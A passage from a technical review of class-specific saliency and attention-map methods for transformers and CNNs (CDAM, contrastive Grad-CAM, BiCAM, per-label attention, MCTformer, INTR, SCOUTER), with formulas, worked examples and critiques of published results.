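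All four datasets in the table have two classes, positive and negative, so a text with a low score for one nearly always belongs to the other. With a hundred classes, almost every text would have a low score for any given class, so the references might seldom come from the class a user wants to compare.

### CDAM and its test of class sensitivity

For vision transformers, Brocki and colleagues compute the same kind of product at only one point in the network. Their method, CDAM, takes the vector $T_i$ of each patch as it enters the last attention layer, after normalisation, and multiplies it by the gradient of the class score:

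$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

The sum runs over the components $j$ of the vector. The formula contains no attention weight, but Brocki and colleagues noticed that patches with zero attention always had a CDAM score of zero. They concluded that CDAM scales the attention weight by the patch's relevance to the class, although they had no theoretical argument for why every other term should vanish.

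The other terms don't need to vanish. Take one attention head, let $g$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output, $v_i$ the patch's value vector, and $e_i$ the raw number that softmax turns into $\alpha_i$. Ignoring constant terms in the key and value calculations, the formula works out to

$$S_{i,c} = \alpha_i\Big[\,g\cdot v_i + e_i\; g\cdot\Big(v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big)\Big]$$

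The second term arises because changing a patch's vector also changes its attention weight. The derivative of softmax has a factor of $\alpha_i$, so both terms contain $\alpha_i$, and only the bracketed part differs between classes. A patch with zero attention in the last layer therefore gets a CDAM score of zero for every class.

CDAM can also compute a map for a concept that has no class score. It averages the final [CLS] vectors of example images of the concept and uses the similarity between that average and the input's [CLS] vector in place of the class score. When 30 zebra pictures defined the concept, the map of an elephant photograph highlighted the wrinkles in the trunk, apparently because the network represents them similarly to stripes.

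Brocki and colleagues tested class sensitivity on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each contain objects of two or more classes. They blurred pixels from most to least important according to one class's map, then in the opposite order, and tracked that class's score. The area between the two score curves measures how well the map ranks the pixels for that class. They then repeated the test using the map for another class in the picture, while still tracking the first class's score. A class-agnostic method produces the same map for every class, so the difference between the two areas is zero.

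| Method | Area with the right class's map | Loss with the other class's map |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 708 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 540 |
| Input × gradient | 439 | 433 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 643 | 293 |
| Last-layer attention | 393 | 0 |

Smooth and Integrated CDAM average 50 maps made from slightly altered vectors. "Attention × gradient, all layers" is the successor to Chefer and colleagues' method. With the right class's map, it did as well as Grad-CAM and slightly better than CDAM. With the wrong class's map, it scored 350, more than half its score with the right map, so its maps for the two classes must have been similar. CDAM scored −107 with the wrong map, so its ranking was partly reversed, probably because objects that support one class count against the other.

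Integrated gradients ranks next after the CDAM variants in the written summary of these results, but Grad-CAM's 681 is higher and close to Integrated CDAM's 708. Brocki and colleagues think Grad-CAM and CDAM both respond to the class because they use gradients at a late layer.

These photographs make the task fairly easy because the classes in each one belong to separate objects. The researchers excluded pairs of labels that describe the same object, such as "notebook" and "laptop". A good score shows that a method can point to the dog for "dog" and the fish for "fish", but not that it can explain why a network chose one breed over another when a single dog is the evidence for both.

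### Subtracting the other classes

To explain a choice between two breeds, it is natural to map the difference between them. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) studied relevance propagation in convolutional networks. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary version gave the same map for both classes. Their contrastive version, which compares the relevance of the chosen class with that of the others, highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". They found that the contrastive maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense to people.

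Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extended the idea to any explanation that uses gradients. If $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for class $t$, their version subtracts a weighted average of the maps for all other classes:

$$\phi^t_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t} a_s\,\phi^s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

The weight $a_s$ is larger for competing classes to which the network gives a higher probability. If a network gives "husky" 60 percent, "malamute" 30 percent and "wolf" 10 percent, the method subtracts three quarters of the malamute's map and one quarter of the wolf's from the husky's map.

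For most gradient methods, nobody has to compute all those maps. Raising the score of class $t$ changes its probability at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$, and raising the score of another class $s$ changes it at the rate $-p_t p_s$. Taking the gradient of the probability $p_t$ therefore gives

$$\phi^t_{\text{prob}} = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\,\phi^s\Big)$$

and $p_s/(1-p_t)$ equals $a_s$. Starting the backward pass after the softmax instead of before it produces the contrastive map, up to a constant factor. The method has to keep negative values, though, or the subtraction no longer works.

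In the sled dog example, Grad-CAM's maps for the husky and the malamute differed only at the ears, which scored 9 for the husky and 6 for the malamute. If these are the only two classes, the contrastive map gives the ears 3 for the husky and −3 for the malamute, and gives the muzzle and snow 0 for both. This removes the muzzle from both maps, whereas CASE left it in the malamute's.

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the main results despite missing code, an error in one equation and a misreported setting. They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, which contradicts the original claim that ordinary maps are mostly positive. Their review also compared three ways to subtract competing classes. Subtracting the plain average of all other classes changed almost nothing, since each competitor then has a tiny weight. Subtracting only the strongest competitor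 made the maps of the top two classes exact opposites. Subtracting a weighted average gave similar maps but could include a third plausible class.

The weighted contrastive version makes little difference when one class dominates. On bird photographs where the model's second choice had a probability below 10 percent, and usually near zero, both maps were about equally good at finding the regions that support the first choice. Keeping only those regions gave the first choice a relative probability of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Without a strong rival, the weighted average spreads over many classes whose maps cancel out, leaving the ordinary map.

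A developer who asks why a network confidently mistook a great white for a tiger shark needs to subtract the great white's map directly. Otherwise, the weights would make that map's effect negligible, because the network gave the great white almost no probability. Eriksson and colleagues similarly note that comparing the correct class with the wrong one is useful even when one class dominates.

### One name for many computations

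Eriksson and colleagues also applied contrastive Grad-CAM to a vision transformer trained to recognise dishes. Most of the maps had no visible connection to the image. The few good ones came from layers the researchers chose separately for particular images. They attribute the poor maps to the way attention mixes information between patches.

Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. For a plate of food that the network classified as both pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and the contrastive version gave even sharper maps. The evidence is all example pictures. The review's abstract describes the method as working on vision transformers, but this is true only of the rollout version.

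Grad-CAM needs a grid of places and a set of channels, and a convolutional network supplies both. A transformer has no single equivalent. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit from August 2026, list six places in each layer that could serve as the feature map:

- the normalised vectors that enter the attention step
- the attention weights
- the output of each attention head
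- the normalised vectors that enter the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately
- the output of the feed-forward step
- the output of the whole layer

A user also has to weight the channels, either with the gradient at the [CLS] token or with the average gradient over the patches. In a standard transformer with 12 layers, these choices alone allow 144 different maps for one image and one class.

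Wall and colleagues collected 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did, and those 26 included 13 different adaptations. Another 101 cited only the methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a software library. In 135 of the 175 papers, the maps served only as illustrations.

Wall and colleagues drew the maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank, for the same reason that AttCAT's last layer contributes nothing. Because they tested only this image and the predicted class, their results can't show which version is most faithful or separates classes best.

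Grad-CAM's performance on transformers varied across the results above. Chefer and colleagues used the last layer's [CLS] attention as the feature map, which they call the best way they found to apply Grad-CAM, and it did worse than attention rollout. Brocki and colleagues used the outputs of the final attention layer, and Grad-CAM came close to the best methods for class sensitivity. Eriksson and colleagues also used attention outputs and got mostly nonsense. The networks and images differed as well, so the choice of feature map may not be the whole explanation. Still, saying that a method is better than Grad-CAM on a transformer means little unless the researchers state which version of Grad-CAM they used.

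### Evidence against a class

Grad-CAM and Chefer and colleagues' methods remove negative values. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep them and draw them in a second colour. Their method, BiCAM, takes the output $o^{(l,m)}$ that each attention head passes to the [CLS] token, finds its gradient, and scores each patch by

$$s_{i,c} = \sum_l\sum_m \tilde\alpha_i^{(l,m)} \left( v_i^{(l,m)} \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o^{(l,m)}} \right)$$

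In a network with one attention layer, this is again the signed product of attention weight and class evidence. BiCAM sums the product over the last 8 of 12 layers. The tilde marks attention weights that BiCAM softens by halving the raw scores before the softmax, so the map uses weights that differ from those the network used.

For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM's map for "tusker" marked the elephant as support and the zebra as counter-evidence, and its map for "zebra" did the opposite. On photographs with several labelled objects, the positive half of the map overlapped the target object slightly better than the best older method. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.370 against 0.356 on one dataset and 0.297 against 0.281 on another. The negative half overlapped the other objects less well, at 0.259 and 0.114. BiCAM also did better in tests that remove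 patches, scoring 0.463 against 0.427 on the first dataset.

Su and Luo chose the number of layers and the amount of softening that located objects best, although other settings more faithfully showed what the network used in their own tests. Using all 12 layers raised the patch-removal score from 0.463 to 0.475 but cut the overlap with the target from 0.370 to 0.284. Stronger softening had a similar effect.

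The sign of a word's evidence for a single class can also change without changing the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every class vector changes all the class scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose this adds 5 to $w_c^\top h_i$ for "minister" in both classes. Its product for sport goes from −0.4 to 1.6, so the word now seems to support sport instead of counting against it, but the difference between sport and politics is still −1.6. AttCAT and CDAM have the same weakness because they also start from one class score. Contrastive maps avoid it because anything added equally to both classes cancels out.

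Su and Luo warn more narrowly that a negative value describes the effect of a tiny change to the patch's vector, not what would happen without the patch. They also acknowledge that they have not tested the maps with users.

### Limits of computing the map afterwards

The methods mostly multiply the same few quantities and differ in where they do it and what they keep:

| Method | What it multiplies | Layers | Negative values |
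|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | relevance and attention gradient | all | removed |
| Its successor | attention and attention gradient | all | removed |
| AttCAT | attention, vector and vector gradient | all | kept |
| Contrast-CAT | as AttCAT, minus a reference vector | all | kept |
| CDAM | vector and vector gradient | last | kept |
| BiCAM | attention, value and output gradient | last 8 of 12 | kept |

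CDAM explains only the last layer and the classifier on top of it, where each vector already mixes information from many patches. Multiplying the tables of all layers traces the information back to the input. The successor to Chefer and colleagues' method does this, but it separated classes much less well than CDAM. In the breast MRI comparison, however, a similar method did better than any that used only attention. These results don't settle which layers a map should cover, and the answer may depend on the model.

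Removing negative values hides the evidence against a class. A user who sees only the positive map for politics might think nothing in the headline counted against that class.

If two class scores respond identically to every vector inside the network, their gradients are the same in every layer, and every method in the table returns the same map for both classes. A contrastive map between them is then blank, which is accurate because no part of the input favours either class.

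Contrastive maps are more misleading when two classes nearly tie. If the husky and malamute scores differ only slightly at the ears, the map contains very small numbers, and scaling it for display makes the ears as bright as in a clear decision. Printing the gap between the two scores next to the map would help, because a gap near zero means the model barely preferred one class. To make the two scores depend on different places, a developer has to change the model or its training.

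## Models that give each class its own attention

The most direct change to the architecture replaces the classifier's single query with a learned query $u_c$ for each class. Every class then has its own attention weights, its own average vector and its own score:

$$\alpha_{i,c} = \frac{\exp(u_c^\top h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_c^\top h_j)}, \qquad z_c = \sum_i \alpha_{i,c}\,h_i, \qquad y_c = w_c^\top z_c + b_c$$

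Researchers call this per-label attention. Writing the average out inside the score gives

$$y_c = \sum_i \alpha_{i,c}\,(w_c^\top h_i) + b_c$$

When all classes share the same attention weights, only $w_c^\top h_i$ depends on the class. In these models the attention weights also depend on the class, so the model computes $n \times C$ weights instead of $n$, and a user can read a heatmap for any class directly from them without computing a gradient.

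For the headline "minister praises striker", with the same $w_c^\top h_i$ as before, a politics query that gives the three words the raw numbers 2, 0 and 0 produces softmax weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A sport query that gives them 0, 0 and 2 produces weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The scores become 2.25 for politics and 3.04 for sport, and the probability of sport rises from 60 to 69 percent. The politics heatmap now highlights "minister" and the sport heatmap highlights "striker".

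These formulas don't force the queries to differ, though. If training made every $u_c$ the same, the model would be the old classifier with shared weights, and it could still classify well because each class keeps its own $w_c$.

### One hospital note, many codes

Per-label attention suits tasks where one document gets many labels. The standard example is hospital coding, where coders read a patient's discharge summary and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In MIMIC-IV, a large set of anonymised hospital records, a summary typically has about 16 of nearly 8,000 codes.

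Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested three coding models in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. CAML encodes the text with a convolutional network, so each word's vector covers only a short window. LAAT uses a recurrent network that reads in both directions, and PLM-ICD uses a transformer pretrained on medical text. CAML computes its weights as above, while LAAT and PLM-ICD first pass each vector through a shared matrix and a tanh. All three turn each code's score into a separate probability, since many codes can be correct at once.

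To test faithfulness, the researchers kept only the tokens (words or word pieces) with the largest weights and measured how much the models' precision on their top-ranked codes fell. PLM-ICD needed 200 tokens, 11 to 16 percent of the text, to stay within 10 percent of its original precision on the 50 most frequent codes. On the full set of codes, it lost 25 percent of its precision.

They then removed the highlighted tokens instead. LAAT's precision fell the most. PLM-ICD's fell less, and on the older records it fell even less than CAML's. Li, Schlegel and colleagues suggest that this drop was small because pretraining lets PLM-ICD recover the diagnosis from the remaining text, and not because its weights are the least faithful, which would be the usual interpretation. Hospital notes often repeat a finding or list a drug that implies it, so a model that can use every mention loses little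 precision when one is removed.

Precision over a ranked list of codes also doesn't measure the label specificity that per-label attention should add, such as whether the tokens highlighted for the diabetes code matter more to that code than to the kidney disease code.

To measure plausibility, a medically trained annotator marked the passages that support each code in 150 summaries, 5,391 passages in all. The table gives the F1 score, in percent, between these passages and several kinds of highlighted text. The last column also counts a match when the same word appears elsewhere in the note.

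| Source of the highlighted text | Same token, same place | Same token, any place |
|---|---|---|
| CAML, 200 tokens | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| LAAT, 200 tokens | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD, 200 tokens | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Medical terms linked to the code | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 37.3 |

The attention scores look very low, but this may be partly due to the number of tokens selected. An average code had about 13 annotated tokens. If the researchers selected 200 tokens for each code, a selection that contained all 13 would still score only about 12 percent. With 50 tokens, the maximum would be about 42 percent, and PLM-ICD then scored 8.1 on the 50 most frequent codes, against Gemini's 29.4. So the gap is real, though smaller than it looks in the table. Agreement between human annotators was also limited. A second annotator checked some of the codes in 13 summaries and matched the first with a token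 F1 of 53.

The researchers gave Gemini a note and a code and prompted it to pick out supporting passages, so its answer would be the same whichever model had assigned the code. Its passages are plausible, but they don't show what PLM-ICD used, so its score doesn't make it a better explainer of these models.

Low overlap may also occur because token vectors contain information from neighbouring tokens. A query that puts its weight on the comma beside "diabetes" would have zero token overlap even if the model relied on the diagnosis.

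In an earlier comparison, *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) found that a much simpler method gave more convincing explanations than attention. The researchers trained 8,922 linear models on word counts, one for each code, to reproduce the probabilities from DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the codes' written descriptions. They then used a classifier in place of a clinician to rate 99 explanations from each method. The classifier rated 65 of the linear models' explanations as informative, compared with 48 from DR-CAML's attention and 44 from CAML's.

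The linear models closely reproduced the ordering of DR-CAML's predictions (AUC 0.995, where 1 is perfect). They were much worse at reproducing its yes-or-no decisions (F1 0.416), partly because their outputs are not proper probabilities. The linear models' word lists are therefore uncertain evidence of why DR-CAML made its predictions. Still, a developer who only wants a convincing passage for each code doesn't seem to need per-label attention.

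### One [CLS] token per class

A vision transformer can get a map for each class in the same way, by having more than one [CLS] token. Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-class Token Transformer for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, put one token per class in front of the image patches. They wanted to outline objects after training only on image-level labels such as "dog" and "sofa". Their model, MCTformer, computes each class score by averaging the $D$ components of that class's final token $T_c$:

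$$y_c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} T_{c,j}$$

This readout has no learned parameters. The dog score comes only from the dog token, and training compares it directly with the label "dog". The attention weights from the dog token to the patches, averaged over the last three layers, then serve as the dog map.

Xu and colleagues measured localisation on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They divided the area shared by the map and the true outline by the total area the two cover, then averaged over classes to get the mIoU. The attention maps alone scored 47.2 percent. TS-CAM, an earlier method that combines a single token's class-agnostic attention with a class activation map, scored 29.9 percent, or 41.3 percent after a small fix.

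Replacing the average readout with a learned linear layer lowered the mIoU to 41.5 percent, and taking the largest component instead lowered it to 26.8 percent. Xu and colleagues say the linear layer's extra parameters make discriminative localisation harder to learn. That fits the worry about identical queries, because the network can also store what separates the classes in a learned layer. Their explanation for the second drop, that taking the maximum favours a single patch, doesn't match their formula, which pools over a token's components and not over patches.

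The best maps combined attention with a class activation map computed from the patches. Multiplying the two raised the mIoU to 58.2 percent, and smoothing the result with the attention between patches raised it to 61.7 percent. *MCTformer+* (2023) later added a contrastive module to make the class tokens more discriminative, which suggests that giving each class its own token had not separated the classes enough.

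Hanna and Borth (2025) report in *Know Your Attention Maps* that their transformer produced maps with accurate shapes but labelled with the wrong classes, especially "building", "sky" and "wall". This can happen when a linear layer computes the class scores from the tokens. The layer can learn to compute the sky score from the wall token, and the heatmap labelled "wall" then shows the sky.

To fix this, in each training step they randomly choose half the tokens of the classes absent from the image and set those tokens' final vectors to zero. If the sky score depended on the wall token, it would fail on many pictures of sky without a wall, so training pushes each class's score to depend on its own token. Performance improved as the masking rate rose to about 50 percent, then levelled off or dropped slightly.

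With masking, the mIoU rose from 71.6 to 72.7 percent on PASCAL VOC and from 41.9 to 43.2 percent on COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes. Hanna and Borth call this improvement considerable, but a gain of about one point is small compared with the mislabelling in their example maps. They present the figures as scores for the attention-based outlines, but elsewhere in the paper they give the same figures as scores for a second network trained on those outlines. That network may have smoothed over some of the errors.

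mIoU rewards a map for covering the object, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Eshghi and colleagues' review of class activation maps also lists class specificity and background control among the problems that remain difficult for methods of this kind.

### A scoring vector that all classes share

INTR, a classifier for closely related species and objects, goes further than MCTformer in tying scores to attention. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, give each class a query and then score every class with the same vector $w$. If $v_n$ is the value vector of patch $n$, the score is

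$$y_c = \sum_n \alpha_{n,c}\,s_n, \qquad s_n = w^\top v_n$$

The number $s_n$ is the same for every class, so classes can differ only in how their attention weights are distributed over the patches. Two classes with identical weights get identical scores, and the model can't choose between them. For the model to classify correctly, the true class must have more weight than the other classes on patches with high $s_n$.

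This constraint is real but weaker than it looks. Suppose one patch has an $s_n$ of 20 and another has −20. Moving 0.05 of the attention from the low patch to the high one raises a class's score by 2, which gives it a probability of 88 percent against an otherwise identical rival. The two classes' heatmaps would look almost the same. A heatmap of $\alpha_{n,c}$ also leaves out the sign of $s_n$, so a bright patch can lower the class's score.

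The argument also covers only one attention block. The full model stacks six decoder layers, in which the queries exchange information with one another. Decoders of this type have skip connections that carry each query past the attention step, so two classes could in principle have similar attention weights in the last layer and still get different scores.

The accuracy figures below compare INTR with ResNet-50, in percent:

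| Dataset | ResNet-50 | INTR |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (525 species) | 98.5 | 97.4 |
| Birds (CUB, 200 species) | 83.8 | 71.8 |
| Butterflies | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| Fish | 71.9 | 81.1 |
| Dogs | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| Pets | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| Cars | 89.3 | 86.8 |
| Aircraft | 80.9 | 76.1 |

INTR did worse on six of the eight datasets. Paul and colleagues attribute the 12-point deficit on CUB to cluttered backgrounds and small birds, since images in the other bird dataset are cropped around the animal. INTR did have one advantage, because its backbone had also been trained on object detection.

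Paul and colleagues say accuracy wasn't their goal, and they judge the explanations mostly by example. When they removed the red spots from a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, INTR no longer recognised it. When they recoloured a Baltimore oriole's belly to look like an orchard oriole's, INTR classified it as an orchard oriole. These edits show that the model depends on the features its maps highlight, at least in the chosen pictures.

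Their most interesting experiment varied the contrast class. *Heliconius melpomene* and *Heliconius elevatus* have nearly the same wing pattern. With all 65 butterfly queries active, the map for *melpomene* highlighted features that separate it from butterflies in general. When the researchers set every query except these two to zero, the map moved to small details that biologists use to tell the two species apart. This is close to what the developer with the misidentified shark needs. But zeroing the other queries changes the calculation, so the new map explains a choice between two species rather than the original choice among 65.

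Prompt-CAM applies class queries to a pretrained vision transformer with frozen weights. According to *CARE* (2026), it adds learned prompt vectors for each class, predicts from their outputs and uses the attention from each prompt to the patches as that class's map. Earlier prompt methods also adapted frozen transformers efficiently but gave no class-specific explanations. Freezing also helps faithfulness because training can change the patch vectors only through the prompts, although the mixing between patches from pretraining remains. *CARE* keeps the same route from attention to prediction and adds training terms that make the attention heads more varied and more compact.

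### Class attention for time series

Researchers working on text and images have mostly given each class its own attention to get separate attention maps, but Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022) did so to improve accuracy in *Class-Specific Attention (CSA) for Time-Series Classification*. Their motivating example is a set of share prices in which the early days identify a falling company and the later days a rising one.

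CSA is a module that fits into an existing network. For each class, it averages the query and key vectors of all the training examples with that label. It multiplies these averages to get a table of scores between time steps, $S_c$, and then adds the difference from the average table of the other classes:

$$S'_c = S_c + \left|\,S_c - \bar S_{\neg c}\,\right|$$

A softmax turns $S'_c$ into the class's attention weights. Because of the absolute value, the added term raises the entries where the class scores either unusually high or unusually low.

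Hao and colleagues added CSA to five networks and tested them on 28 datasets with several variables and 12 with one. Accuracy improved in 88 of 131 comparisons (67 percent) on the multivariable datasets and 48 of 60 (80 percent) on the single-variable ones, but the improvement was statistically significant in only 15 (11 percent) and 8 (13 percent). Chance alone would produce significant improvements in a few percent of comparisons, so CSA probably does help sometimes, but most of the improvements are too small to distinguish from noise. Seven of the eight significant improvements on single-variable data came from one recurrent network, which was the weakest model without CSA.

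CSA can't explain individual predictions. Its attention weights are fixed after training, so every test series gets the same weights for a given class. A heart trace with an irregular beat at the second time step gets the same weights as one with an irregular beat at the fiftieth. The weights show which time steps tended to matter for a class during training.

### Confident maps for absent classes

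In per-label attention, the softmax makes every class's weights sum to one, even when the input contains nothing relevant to the class. The softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so −8, −10 and −9 give exactly the same weights as 2, 0 and 1. The table shows the effect for a classifier that can also choose "weather". It also includes a sigmoid, which maps each number separately to a value between 0 and 1.

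| Word | Weather, raw | Weather, softmax | Weather, sigmoid | Sport, raw | Sport, softmax | Sport, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minister | −8 | 0.67 | 0.0003 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| praises | −10 | 0.09 | 0.00005 | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| striker | −9 | 0.24 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The softmax map for weather marks "minister" as strongly as a real topic word. The classifier may still correctly judge that the headline isn't about weather, because the score $y_c$ can be very low, but the map alone doesn't show that score.

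Training can make such a map worse than arbitrary. When a text lacks a class, the loss lowers the class's score, and one way to do that is to move attention toward the words that count most against the class. So the brightest word in the sport heatmap may be the best evidence against sport when sport is absent, though it is probably evidence for sport when sport is present, and the heatmap shows both in the same colour.

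This problem matters most when there are many classes. A medical coding model computes a map for each of its thousands of codes, nearly all of which are absent from a given note. Software can hide the problem by showing maps only for the codes the model assigns, but a coder who asks why the model left out a code will still get a map that looks like support for it.

In MCTformer, the softmax also runs over the other class tokens, so an absent class could put its weight there and leave little for the patches. Xu and colleagues then rescale each map to run from zero to the same maximum, which would make a faint map as bright as any other. In INTR, the query for an absent class can only spread its weight across the patches. In one misclassified photograph of a painted bunting, the true class's attention was scattered instead of concentrated on the bird's markings, and Paul and colleagues interpreted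 this as a sign that the query had not located its class in the image.

### Maps that can go blank

SCOUTER, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid. The classifier has one slot per class, which is a vector that it starts at random and updates three times by comparing it with the image. The final comparison gives each place $i$ a weight $a_{i,c}$ between 0 and 1. The class score is

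$$y_c = \sum_i a_{i,c}\,m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the sum of the feature maps at place $i$. It is never negative and is the same for every class. As in INTR, classes can differ only through their weights. But here the weights have no fixed sum, and a class can get a low score only if its weights are small wherever $m_i$ is large. A map for an absent class should therefore be nearly blank.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes. They grouped the wrong classes by how close they are to the true class in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree by meaning, and measured how much of the image each map covered by adding up its pixel weights. SCOUTER has a positive and a negative version.

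| Class the map explains | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Very similar | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Similar | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Dissimilar | 0.4% | 2.0% |

In the positive version, the true class's map covers twelve times as much as a dissimilar class's map. A very similar class's map covers about half as much as the true class's map, as it should when the two classes share evidence. The size of the map carries information that a softmax removes, provided the software draws all classes on one scale.

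The negative version multiplies every score by −1. The correct class then gets the highest score by having almost no weight anywhere, while every wrong class needs bright areas on its map to lower its score. These areas show why the model rejected that class. In one image of a hen, the negative map for a similar bird marks the hen's wattle. Li, Wang and colleagues wanted such maps for medicine because doctors also need reasons to rule out a disease. They point out that evidence for glaucoma may differ from evidence against a normal eye.

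However, the positive and negative maps come from separately trained networks, so a doctor who sees both is looking at explanations of two models that may disagree. The signed products discussed earlier give evidence for and against a class from a single model.

SCOUTER's maps also did well in deletion tests, where lower scores are better, with 0.14 for the best setting and 0.50 for Grad-CAM. But the Grad-CAM maps came from a different network with an ordinary final layer, so some of the gap may come from how the two networks react to missing pixels. SCOUTER's accuracy was close to the ordinary network's on the 100 ImageNet classes (79.9 against 80.8 percent for the smallest backbone) but as much as 3.8 points lower on birds.

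A term in the training loss penalises the total weight and keeps the maps small. Without it, some slots spread over broad areas. The size of a map therefore depends partly on how strong the developer makes this penalty. The heatmap also leaves out $m_i$, so a place can be bright but contribute nothing because the feature maps are zero there.

### Cost as the number of classes grows

Giving each class its own attention map requires a separate set of weights for every class. For a hospital note of 1,700 tokens and a model with 8,900 codes, that is about 15 million weights. *A Pseudo Label-wise Attention Network for Automatic ICD Coding* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reduces this number by learning a much smaller set of attention patterns and combining them in different proportions for each code. The model used about 30 percent of the memory of models with full per-label attention, and it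 scored best among the methods they compared.

The saving makes the explanations less specific to each code, because a code's map is now roughly a mixture of the shared patterns, and similar codes get similar mixtures. Wu and colleagues intend this, since they expect related diseases to depend on the same passages. But coders have the most trouble telling related codes apart, such as those for two kinds of diabetes.

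For models with one [CLS] token per class, the main computational burden is the attention table, which has a row and a column for every token. With 196 patches and 20 classes, the table is only about 20 percent larger than with a single [CLS] token, but with 1,000 classes it's about 37 times larger. Hanna and Borth acknowledge that memory and parameters grow with the number of classes, and that pruning attention heads only partly offsets this. INTR has to process all its queries together, so it slows down once the number of classes exceeds the number of positions in the feature map, about 950 for a typical bird photograph. Paul and colleagues expect fine-grained tasks to have fewer classes than that.

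SCOUTER handles far fewer classes, because its training becomes unstable above 100. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that as the number of classes grows, it gets harder to find evidence that appears in every image of one class and in no other class. A 2024 successor, *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier*, also uses a single module of slots as its classifier.

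### Separate weights without faithful weights

Giving each class its own attention weights removes one cause of identical maps, but the other reasons to doubt attention remain. The heatmap still omits the sign of $w_c^\top h_i$, so in a note that says "no sign of diabetes", it may highlight "diabetes" for a code the model has rejected.

As with shared attention, many sets of weights can give the same average vector, and this is now true for each of the $C$ classes. Paul and colleagues argue that INTR is safer because changing its weights at prediction time would noticeably change its output. This follows from the formula for a single block when weight moves between patches with different $s_n$. Moving weight between patches with equal $s_n$ changes the map but not the score.

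With separate queries, unlike with shared attention, the maps for two classes can differ even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a discharge summary mentions diabetic kidney damage twice, once under the history and once under the diagnosis. The two mentions have slightly different vectors because the surrounding words differ. The diabetes query might put most of its weight on the first mention and the kidney query on the second, even though either mention would support either code. The maps would barely overlap, and a medical coder could reasonably conclude that the two codes rest on different findings. A training penalty on overlap would push the model toward this split.

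## Training penalties on overlap between classes

An overlap penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when the maps of two classes highlight the same positions. Training lowers it along with the classification error, which changes the network itself. The contrastive methods described earlier change only the maps.

In *Sharpen Focus*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers with a penalty on overlap between the maps for different classes. They call these maps "attention", but the maps are class activation maps computed from gradients in ordinary convolutional networks. They first found that, in ImageNet photographs that VGG-19 misclassified, the Grad-CAM map for the correct class often overlapped heavily with the map for the wrong class the network chose. They attributed the errors to these shared regions and expected a network with separate maps to make fewer.

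### The separation loss

The loss compares two maps of each training image. One belongs to the correct class. The other belongs to the most confusing class, which is whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability for that image. CASE, by contrast, chose its contrast classes once for the whole dataset, from a confusion matrix. If $A^{\text{true}}_i$ and $A^{\text{conf}}_i$ are the two maps at place $i$, and $M_i$ is a mask, the separation loss is

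$$L_{\text{sep}} = 2\,\frac{\sum_i \min\!\left(A^{\text{true}}_i,\, A^{\text{conf}}_i\right) M_i}{\sum_i \left(A^{\text{true}}_i + A^{\text{conf}}_i\right)}$$

The overlap between the maps at each location is the smaller of their two values. The loss is 1 when the maps are identical and lie entirely inside the mask, and 0 when they do not overlap inside it.

The mask limits the comparison to the object, so that noise in the background doesn't count:

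$$M_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-100\,(A^{\text{true}}_i - \sigma)\right)}$$

The threshold $\sigma$ is 55 percent of the highest value in the correct class's map from the last layer. The factor of 100 makes the mask almost exactly 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. "The object" therefore means the region where the correct class's map is already above the threshold.

The table shows an example for an image with four cells. The correct class's map peaks at 0.9, so the threshold is 0.495 and the mask covers the first two cells.

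| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Confusing class, overlapping | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5625 |
| Confusing class, moved away | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
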